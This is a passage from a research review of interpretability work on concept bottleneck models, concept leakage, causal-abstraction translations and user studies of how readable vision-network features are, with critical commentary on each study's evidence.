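Relations between concepts need a separate condition. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person who knows this expects a machine's temperature and colour variables to change together. They do if both variables are aligned and someone heats the metal. But if an engineer raises the machine's temperature variable without heating the metal, and the machine has no link between the two variables, the colour variable stays the same. Both variables are named correctly, but the person's knowledge of how temperature affects colour leads her to the wrong prediction.

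Marconato and colleagues do not treat perfect alignment as sufficient, since a reader may still be confused or overloaded, or as necessary, since people communicate well enough with words they use slightly differently. Someone who asks whether an apple is ripe needs the machine's "red" to match hers, but its "blue" can differ.

### Translations that are too powerful

The knob test assumes that a suitable translation between the machine's variables and the person's is available. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a user can apply such a translation. She can translate the input into her own terms and predict the answer herself, or she can run the model and translate its answer. If the model is interpretable to her, both give the same result. Checking this for every input is infeasible, since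 even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels number 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Many translations may also exist, and some do not preserve meaning. In a sound translation, each word still refers to the same set of objects, as when "black" is translated as "noir".

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that a match can mean very little if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. The paper examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one task, the network is given four items and has to say whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" is the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?" A natural algorithm works out the two answers separately and then compares them.

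To test whether the network does this, a researcher first chooses a reversible translation φ that turns the activations h of one layer into new variables, and assigns some of these variables to the answer for the first pair. She runs the network on one input but replaces those variables with the values they take for another input. She then translates back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish. If the network stores the answer for the first pair in those variables, its output should match what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The score is the proportion of swaps where the two outputs match. The test is stricter than a linear probe because it checks whether the network's output depends on the variable.

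Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect translation exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives correct answers on the task.

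Roughly, the second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough φ can calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated at that point and place the result in a new variable. The third assumption guarantees that, after a swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that make the rest of the network produce the desired output. This works even for an algorithm that nobody would seriously propose, as long as it gets the right answers.

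The proof shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some from data. They compared one that left the neurons as they were, a linear one that rotated or reflected the activation space, and a more complex, non-linear one that was itself a reversible neural network. On the equality task, the linear translation matched the natural algorithm much less well in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers. The non-linear translation scored almost perfectly in every layer, and it also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. The added flexibility did not help with an algorithm that simply copies the first item before computing the answer. All three translations scored around 50% on it, perhaps because the non-linear one still wasn't powerful enough.

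A second task used the Pythia family of language models. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm needs one variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear translations matched the algorithm to models of all sizes, and the match was perfect when the models' weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer translation scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. One- and two-layer translations reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear translations came close to perfect scores only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

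A match is evidence about a network only if the translation is too simple to have learned the task itself. Testing on new data helps to expose translations that have. When Sutter and colleagues tested their translations on names absent from the data used to learn them, the scores fell sharply. But nobody has a principled way to decide how simple a translation must be. Even the linear translations sometimes scored higher than the language model did on the task, so they may have learned part of it too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations if there is independent reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity case by case.

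Simple translations are also preferable because a translation lengthens the description a human reader has to follow. If she needs an eight-layer network to turn a variable into "the order of the names", she has a second network to understand. D2 and the requirement that people can simulate a translation both limit its complexity for the reader's sake, regardless of how networks store information.

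### Networks built around named concepts

Engineers can assign human concepts to a network's variables before training instead of searching for a translation afterward. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which the network first predicts a list of human concepts and then predicts its final answer from those alone. To grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, for example, the network predicts ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to predict the grade.

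A network g turns the input x into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and a second network f turns those into the answer ŷ = f(ĉ). An engineer can give almost any standard network this form by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept's label. The two parts can be trained in three ways. In an independent model, f learns from the true concepts. In a sequential model, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In a joint model, both are trained at once to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a larger λ gives the concepts more weight.

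Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The X-ray error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
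| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using human concepts did not increase error on the X-rays and increased it slightly on the birds. It reduced error when the researchers pasted each species onto one type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing, with the joint model misclassifying 48% of birds compared with 63% for the standard network. But these tasks suit the method unusually well, because radiologists use the ten concepts directly to assign the grade and birders reason with the bird attributes. There may be no adequate list of concepts for a task that people do not already solve with a known set.

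The standard networks' representations were not organised around the same concepts. Linear probes on the X-ray network predicted the radiologists' concepts with an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. For the bird attributes, the probe was wrong 9% of the time and the bottleneck models 3%. So a network can grade knees about as well as a bottleneck model without representing the radiologists' concepts in an equally accessible form.

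The design's main attraction is that a person can correct it. If a radiologist sees that what the model took for a bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value in ĉ, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, the model needed several groups of corrections before it improved much. No radiologists took part, and the simulated corrections were always right.

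Corrections did not always help. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, so that the joint model was trained mostly to predict the grade, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The variables still had the names of clinical concepts, but f had learned to use them for something else.

### Other information in a named variable

A variable named for one concept can also carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They built a bottleneck model to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Then they removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and could not help tell odd from even. Without leakage, the model should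 have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor separately, before the second part of the model, so it could not have learned to help with the task. The extra information came from its confidence: it gives a probability rather than a plain "no", and the probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. The output for "is a four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and this direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The second part of the model could therefore use small differences between one "no" and another. Even meaningless concepts, defined at random, leaked information in this way.

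Leaving out a relevant concept makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. A standard network that used the true labels for the two concepts scored 0.875. This is the best possible score with those labels, because they disagree in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, which leaves a quarter of all pairs tied. The bottleneck model scored 0.999. Its two variables also contained information about the third number, and each could predict it with a score of about 0.75.

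A reader who trusted the names of this model's variables would wrongly think that two concepts were nearly enough to determine the answer, and would misjudge from the weights how much each one mattered. Adding an unnamed variable for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the variable did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes contained information about the other two. Forcing the variables to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

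Marconato and colleagues describe leakage as a failure of alignment. In their example, a network learns to report the shape and size of white figures on a black background, with every figure in the centre. When the figures later appear near the corners, the "shape" and "size" variables can partly reveal their positions. Each variable now depends on something other than its own concept, which violates D1. An aligned variable cannot leak, but a variable can predict its own concept accurately without being aligned. De Santis, Bich and colleagues therefore overstate their case in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) when they write that models with labelled concepts always align with human ones. Their claim that alignment is a major challenge for models like theirs, which find their own concepts, is better supported.

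Researchers now commonly measure leakage with mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept Ĉᵢ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept does, so I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). In interconcept leakage, the learned concepts carry more information about each other than the true ones do. A low score can mislead, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found that one had almost no leakage of either kind, but only because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

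### Ways to reduce leakage or make it harmless

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial tasks where the concepts were irrelevant. A model that learns its concepts separately from the task and rounds them cannot leak, by the definition in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a good deal about the data. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, which a doctor might want to know.

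More recent methods try to remove only the unwanted information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes information about the input in the concept variables while preserving their information about the answer. Across six types of bottleneck model and three image datasets, this reduced leakage and raised accuracy on the final task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead restricts which concepts may influence one another and the answer. For example, a designer who knows that beak shape is irrelevant to part of the decision can remove that connection so that no information leaks through it.

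Other designs accept leakage to gain accuracy. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves room for more detail. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may be even less interpretable than the original concept bottleneck models, since the richer representations tend to leak more. But in practice a list of human concepts rarely contains everything a task needs, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing concept-based models to answer from the bottleneck alone can greatly reduce accuracy.

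Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that leakage can be benign if two conditions hold. The unnamed part of the representation must contain the relevant information that the named concepts lack, and the information about each named concept must stay in its own variable. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes.

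As a simplified example, suppose a model predicts severity by adding a "bone spur" variable to an unnamed variable. A patient has a spur and a true severity of 2. The model wrongly sets the spur variable to 0, but the unnamed variable is 2, so the prediction is correct. When the radiologist changes the spur variable to 1, the prediction rises to 3. She is right about the spur, but her correction makes the prediction wrong because the unnamed variable had already made up for the model's mistake.

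Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as η(S) = R_S − R_∅, the average error after the correction minus the average error before it. An existing training method minimises the error after someone has corrected every concept, but a model can have hundreds of concepts, and a busy expert will check only a few. In their experiments, this method reduced the harm from complete corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones, especially when the list of concepts was incomplete. They added a penalty for any rise in error along the way from no corrections to all of them. Training with both objectives made harmful partial corrections much rarer and milder without making the model less accurate.

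The new penalty is useful progress, though more for correcting a model than for understanding one. It ensures that setting a variable to its true value tends to improve the answer, but the variable may still contain information beyond the concept it is named after.

### A missing concept that distorts the others

Incomplete vocabularies cause much of the trouble, so it would help to know when a concept is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sign of a missing concept in the relations between the concepts that people supplied.

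Parisini and colleagues begin with someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes locations by their distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. On a round Earth, a traveller who goes down into the ocean can get closer to both poles at once. She lacks the concept of depth, so the relation between the two distances makes no sense to her. They call a hidden concept frustrating if it is relevant to the task and relates to two known concepts in a way that conflicts with how those two relate to each other.

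To detect frustration, they train three models on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model supplies a direction q for each known concept, and a sparse autoencoder supplies directions d for features that nobody has named. An ordinary classifier shows which changes in the activations affect the answer. They then measure the similarity of two directions u and v as

s(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv)

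The matrix F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over inputs on which the classifier is uncertain, where p is the classifier's predicted probability and g shows how its output changes as each activation changes. Two directions therefore count as similar if they affect the output in similar ways, even if the angle between them in the full activation space is large. Averaging is essential because, for a single input, F measures change along only one direction and frustration cannot appear.

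Two known concepts q₁ and q₂ and an unnamed feature d are frustrated if

sign s(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign[s(q₁, d) · s(q₂, d)]

In the flat-Earth example, the distances to the poles oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Depth opposes both, and the product of two negatives is positive. The strength of the frustration is the size of that product for the unnamed feature with the strongest conflict.

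In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, the score was higher for the round one than for the flat one (p = 0.005). A standard measure of similarity, which ignores the task, showed no clear difference. A further experiment used 600 artificial data sets to test how frustration affects a bottleneck model. When the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones, the model predicted both the answer and the known concepts less accurately than when the hidden concept reinforced them. The ordinary classifier did equally well in both cases, so the task itself had not become harder.

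For this artificial setting, they also derive the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the known concepts alone:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(K/U)

*K* is the strength of the evidence from the known concepts, including what they indicate about hidden concepts through correlation. *U* is the strength of the evidence that cannot be inferred from the known concepts, plus noise. If the two are equal, the best possible accuracy is 75%. Frustration mainly reduces *K*, because the evidence about the hidden concept partly cancels the evidence from the known ones.

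Parisini and colleagues tried the method on two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the hidden concept was the sentiment's intensity, which rises with both. The second task was telling gulls from terns in photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one bottleneck model with the two known concepts and another with all three, then measured frustration between the two known concepts, using the same sparse autoencoder both times.

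Adding the third concept reduced the frustration in both tasks. It also changed the directions the model learned for the first two concepts, even though their labels stayed the same. How well a variable matches one human concept can therefore depend on which other concepts people supply, and checking "positive sentiment" by itself would not reveal this.

The evidence from the real tasks is thin. The p-value was 0.0488 in each, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten overlapping splits of a single data set. The researchers also knew in advance which concept was missing and had chosen it because its correlations formed a frustrating pattern. The tests therefore show that the score responds to a known gap, but not that it can help find an unknown one. A frustrating pattern is also logically consistent, since three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another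 if the correlations are weak enough. A mismatch in signs may therefore just reflect three loosely related concepts. Parisini and colleagues say that adding the concept brings human and machine reasoning closer together, but they measured only directions in activation space and did not ask anyone to interpret the models.

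## Experiments in which people read a network's features

Researchers can test whether a feature is interpretable by showing volunteers examples of what it responds to and asking them to predict its response to something new. Several groups have done this since 2020, mostly with image networks. Their experiments bear on Olah's conjecture that readability rises and then falls as networks get stronger. They also bear on whether people find a network easier to read when it organises things the way they do.

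### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that later studies built on. It used InceptionV1, one of the two networks Olah had compared. In the standard version, a volunteer sees nine images that strongly activate one unit and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new photographs she thinks activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers chose photographs with extreme activations because they wanted to measure the best people could do.

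Ten volunteers were right 92% of the time when the example images were real photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, which a computer makes by adjusting pixels until the unit responds very strongly. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about image networks did no better than those who didn't. Volunteers did well in most layers, whether the units responded to stripes and colours or to parts of objects. A feature therefore doesn't have to be as abstract as "dog" for people to read it, though people have concepts for stripes too.

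Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task to nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million. They tested about 84 randomly chosen units from each network and collected 30 answers about each. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

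With real photographs as examples, volunteers were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to read than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it was unrelated to how well people read their units from real photographs. Networks whose classifications resembled people's weren't easier to read either. These results don't support the rising part of Olah's curve, although AlexNet, the weaker network in his comparison, was not among the nine networks tested.

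The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because they could recognise what a unit responded to most but had a poor idea of how it behaved otherwise. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still very strong. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were real photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that the slightly weaker photographs activated them for a different reason.

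### What volunteers can guess without the explanation

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that volunteers could often choose correctly without understanding the feature. For example, if the images that least activate a unit all show corn, a volunteer can rule out a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit detects.

To check, they repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Volunteers should then have been right 50% of the time. The 62 people tested on ResNet-50 were right 60.0% of the time over 2,480 trials, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32 were right 53.6% of the time over 1,840 trials. Both results are too far above 50% to be plausibly due to luck.

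Accounting for the difference between the two baselines reverses the networks' ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues had ranked ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%, but ResNet-50 gained 23 points over its baseline, while ViT-B/32 gained about 27 over its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends this subtraction in general, defining the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

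Another reasonable correction is to divide each network's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and about 46 for ViT-B/32. By that measure, both gained roughly 57%. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust a three-point difference between networks, but little reason to think that ViT-B/32 is more readable than ResNet-50. It also weakens the finding that all nine networks were about equally readable, since nobody measured baselines for the other seven.

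### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks and used them to compare six vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and process the patches together. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, meaning they learned to predict category labels supplied by people. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, general-purpose networks that engineers adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone.

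The volunteers read sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of convolutional networks, had found that comparing neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. A user study in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found AlexNet's neurons harder to interpret than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most.

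To compare features with similar roles, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model, one from each of 559 broad classes. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to a simple classifier's answer. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Volunteers saw a synthetic image for each feature and nine photographs that strongly activated it, each with a heatmap showing where the feature responded. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people who passed attention and comprehension checks.

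In the pointing task, the volunteer clicks on the place in a new photograph where she expects the feature to respond. Let *p* be the proportion of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value where she clicked, and *p*_μ the same proportion for the average heatmap value. Her score is

s = p / (2p_μ) if p < p_μ, and s = 1/2 + (p − p_μ) / (2(1 − p_μ)) otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to a spaniel's ear and 80% of the pixels are below the average value, so *p*_μ = 0.8. A click on the ear at the 95th percentile scores 0.875, and a click on the lawn at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. A click at the average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. They call this score localizability and report each model's median out of 100.

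Random clicks have an expected score of 0.75 − p_μ/2, which is 0.35 in the example, not 0.5. This expected score is lower for features that respond in one small area than for diffuse ones, so it doesn't give focused features an unfair advantage. A more serious concern is that people rarely click at random. Someone who ignored the explanation and always clicked on the most prominent object could score well on features that respond to such objects. The scores may include some of this guesswork, because the 0.5 mark comes from the heatmap and not from volunteers who clicked without an explanation.

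In the describing task, the volunteer writes a short description of the feature and rates her confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, they cut out a small square around the feature's strongest response in each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to measure how well the description fitted the squares. Unrelated descriptions scored about 0.19 on average. For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different volunteers' descriptions of the same feature were.

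CLIP is one of the six models being compared, so using it as the judge could favour some models. But with six other judges, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last among the five models of the same size. Plausibility is a poor measure of granularity, though. For one feature, the descriptions "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored at most 0.03 apart, even though one names an animal and the other a part of it.

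### Scores for the six models

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The two tasks ranked the models similarly, which suggests that they measure something in common. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size, but they tested only one supervised model of that size. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, scored about the same as CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability.

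The size of ViT-B's lead depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B got 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, so its lead shrank from more than six points to less than two. ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind ViT-B, at 64.9 and 57.8.

The results depended less on the particular sparse autoencoders. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the original features reappeared. Counting only those features changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points.

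### Capability, locality and human similarity judgments

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that the more readable models shared. They used rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on two properties and −1 if the orders are opposite. An asterisk marks a reported p-value below 0.05.

| Property of the model | ρ with localizability | ρ with plausibility | ρ with agreement |
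|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at classifying photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at labelling every pixel | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of activations | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Coarse-grained alignment, THINGS | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Coarse-grained alignment, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Intermediate alignment, Levels | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
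| Fine-grained alignment, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine-grained alignment, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

Colin and colleagues found no significant links with task performance and conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to show this. All six correlations for classifying photographs and labelling pixels are negative, and the strongest, −0.77, is nearly as large as the correlations for THINGS. A moderate trade-off between capability and readability could easily produce these correlations. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. This would fit the falling part of Olah's curve, but they did not test it. Neither this study nor the nine-network study provides evidence that better performance makes networks easier to read.

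Locality measures how far a feature's response is concentrated on a few pixels. For a heatmap **x** with *n* pixels, it is

H = (√n − ‖**x**‖₁/‖**x**‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here ‖**x**‖₁ is the sum of the heatmap values and ‖**x**‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a heatmap of 100 pixels, H is 0 if the response is the same everywhere and 1 if it is all on one pixel. With four equally active pixels it is about 0.89, and with 25 it is about 0.56. A concentrated response shows the reader something definite, such as an ear, whereas with a diffuse one she has to work out what large areas of different pictures have in common. Zhu, Xu and Tao had already built a similar idea into training in *Where and What?* (2021), assuming that people can interpret a variable more easily if it consistently affects one area of an image.

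A feature's locality is separate from its level of abstraction. Features for "ear" and "dog" can both be local, and a feature for "fog" can be diffuse even though everyone knows what fog is. If features are readable because they are local, matching human concepts may matter less than it seems.

Coarse-grained alignment is more relevant to the matching argument. It is agreement with people about similarities between things from broadly different categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The THINGS scores come from people picking the odd one out of three objects. Fine-grained alignment, which concerns similarities within a category, such as between two species of butterfly, had no significant link with readability. Models that relied on the same parts of a picture as people do weren't significantly more readable either.

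This supports a match in how categories relate to one another, but it does not show that individual features must be as broad as human categories. Colin and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to understand a feature if it groups things they consider broadly similar. However, they measured alignment for whole models and compared it with how readable each model's features typically were. A model could place dogs near cats and far from lorries and still have a feature that responds to an odd assortment of dogs.

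The statistical evidence for the link is also weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. With six models and no ties, an exact two-sided test requires a correlation of at least 0.886 to reach the 5% level. The THINGS correlations fall short of that, and their reported p-values match an approximation that is unreliable for so few models. The second coarse-grained dataset, Levels, gave positive but non-significant correlations. Plausibility was linked more strongly to its intermediate level, which compares two photographs of one class with a photograph of another, than to its coarse level. Colin and colleagues also report more than thirty correlations of this kind. If these were independent and there were no real links, one or two would probably reach significance by chance. Seven did, but the correlations are far from independent because the three measures of readability rank the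 models in much the same way.

The links between locality and both localizability and plausibility pass the exact test. However, locality and localizability come from the same heatmaps, and a second measure of how tightly grouped the responses are was significantly linked only with agreement. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how localized an individual unit's activations were and how well people read it. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies differ in several ways, including that one used neurons and the other used sparse autoencoder features, and a relationship among six averages may not hold for individual features.

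Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse-grained alignment may vary together. Ranking the six models by either property gives nearly the same order as ranking them by readability, so comparing these models can't establish which property matters, or whether some third property produces both. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher on localizability than DINOv2. This is encouraging, but the two models also differ in other ways. Researchers could learn more by training the same network twice, once with an objective that encourages locality and once without, and then asking people to read the features of both.

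### Human labels as a possible explanation

Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to foundation-style training because it appeared in models trained with captions and in models trained without them. They do not ask whether ViT-B did best because it had learned from human category labels. That explanation is unconfirmed but plausible. They took features from late in each network, close to where a supervised model must separate the labelled categories. A feature there may be easy to name because people supplied its category during training. It would also tend to respond to the labelled object, where a volunteer might click anyway.

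The choice of photographs may have helped too. The sparse autoencoders, the test photographs and the classifier used to select features all relied on ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted into a thousand categories. That may have given features organised around such categories an advantage they would lose with photographs from another source.

CLIP and SigLIP also learned from human words but did worse than ViT-B, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. However, a caption often describes a whole scene, while a category label names one thing in it, so training on captions may encourage more diffuse features.

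If labels do explain the lead, that would support the idea that a match in vocabulary or granularity helps people read features, but it would provide little evidence about whether networks develop readable features without being given human categories. Researchers could test the explanation by training otherwise identical networks on labels of different breadth, such as "spaniel", "dog" and "animal", and on arbitrary groups of photographs. If labels matter because they match human categories, volunteers should find the network trained on arbitrary groups the hardest to read.

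### Being confident and being right

Volunteers were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, yet it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence was only weakly related to plausibility (ρ = 0.34) and agreement (ρ = 0.30), as some people were confident in inaccurate descriptions and others were unsure of accurate ones. Researchers who judge features by whether they seem to make sense could therefore easily prefer the wrong model. The DINOv2 result is worrying because some had used the model as a reference for interpretable features.

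Confidence sometimes matches accuracy. Borowski and colleagues found that volunteers were both more confident and more accurate with real photographs than with synthetic images. The synthetic images generally helped, but people differed greatly in how much sense the images made to them.

A correct name can also give a false sense of understanding. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to name two sparse autoencoder features and then predict how strongly each would respond to different parts of new photographs. Most people correctly identified "branches" and "water", but the average correlation between their predictions and the true responses was only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and the scores for water varied widely. Seven of the 16 people recognised all or almost all of the photographs that did not activate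 the feature at all, and they had generally written more detailed descriptions than the others. The study covered only two features, but it shows why interpretability requires prediction as well as a name, since someone who correctly names a feature "water" may still not know whether it responds to rain on a window.

### Moving the variables of a disentangled model

Researchers often assume that disentangled representations are easier for people to understand. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, using models that turn a short list of numbers into a picture or graph. Volunteers tried to match a target closely by moving a slider for each number, and they could skip a target after 30 seconds of trying.

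One set of pictures showed simple shapes that varied in form, size, rotation and horizontal and vertical position. Another set showed graphs that combined a sloping line with a wave. For each set, 15 people tried three models with five sliders each. One model's sliders controlled the true factors, such as size or slope. An ordinary autoencoder's sliders mixed the factors heavily. A variational autoencoder, whose training tends to separate factors somewhat better, mixed them less.

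| Targets matched | Ordinary autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Graphs | 34% | 63% | 83% |

Ross and colleagues also asked a few people to think aloud. One person identified all five true factors for the shapes almost immediately but could make no sense of the ordinary autoencoder's sliders. In the variational autoencoder, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, mixing horizontal and vertical position. The person found these sliders confusing and had to experiment more, even though "diagonal" is an ordinary word. So a feature with a short description can be awkward to use if it doesn't match the factors people normally think in.

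Nobody knows the true factors behind pictures of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder with a model trained on labels to give the digit's identity its own slider. Volunteers matched 38% of the targets with the ordinary autoencoder and 73% with the labelled model. They matched 62% with a model trained without labels to make its variables statistically independent. In a separate study, ten people tried to name the sliders. They called the one for the digit's identity "number", "digit" or "class", but agreed much less about what the other models' sliders did. One person felt they understood some sliders but said "there's not an agreed upon word" for them.

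The difference between models was similar with ten variables (35% for the ordinary autoencoder and 71% for the labelled model). The true difference may have been larger, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to match a single target, which left only 42% of volunteers in the autoencoder group, compared with 88% in the labelled-model group.

An easier test gave misleading results. Volunteers saw examples in which one variable was low, medium or high, then had to assign a new example to one of these groups. On the graphs, they were right 81% of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They could often match graphs by appearance without understanding the variable, much as Colin and colleagues' volunteers could manage without useful examples. The true factors were sometimes harder for reasons unrelated to their meaning. For example, a shape turned by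 almost 360 degrees looks the same as one that has hardly turned, even though the first has a high rotation value and the second a low one.

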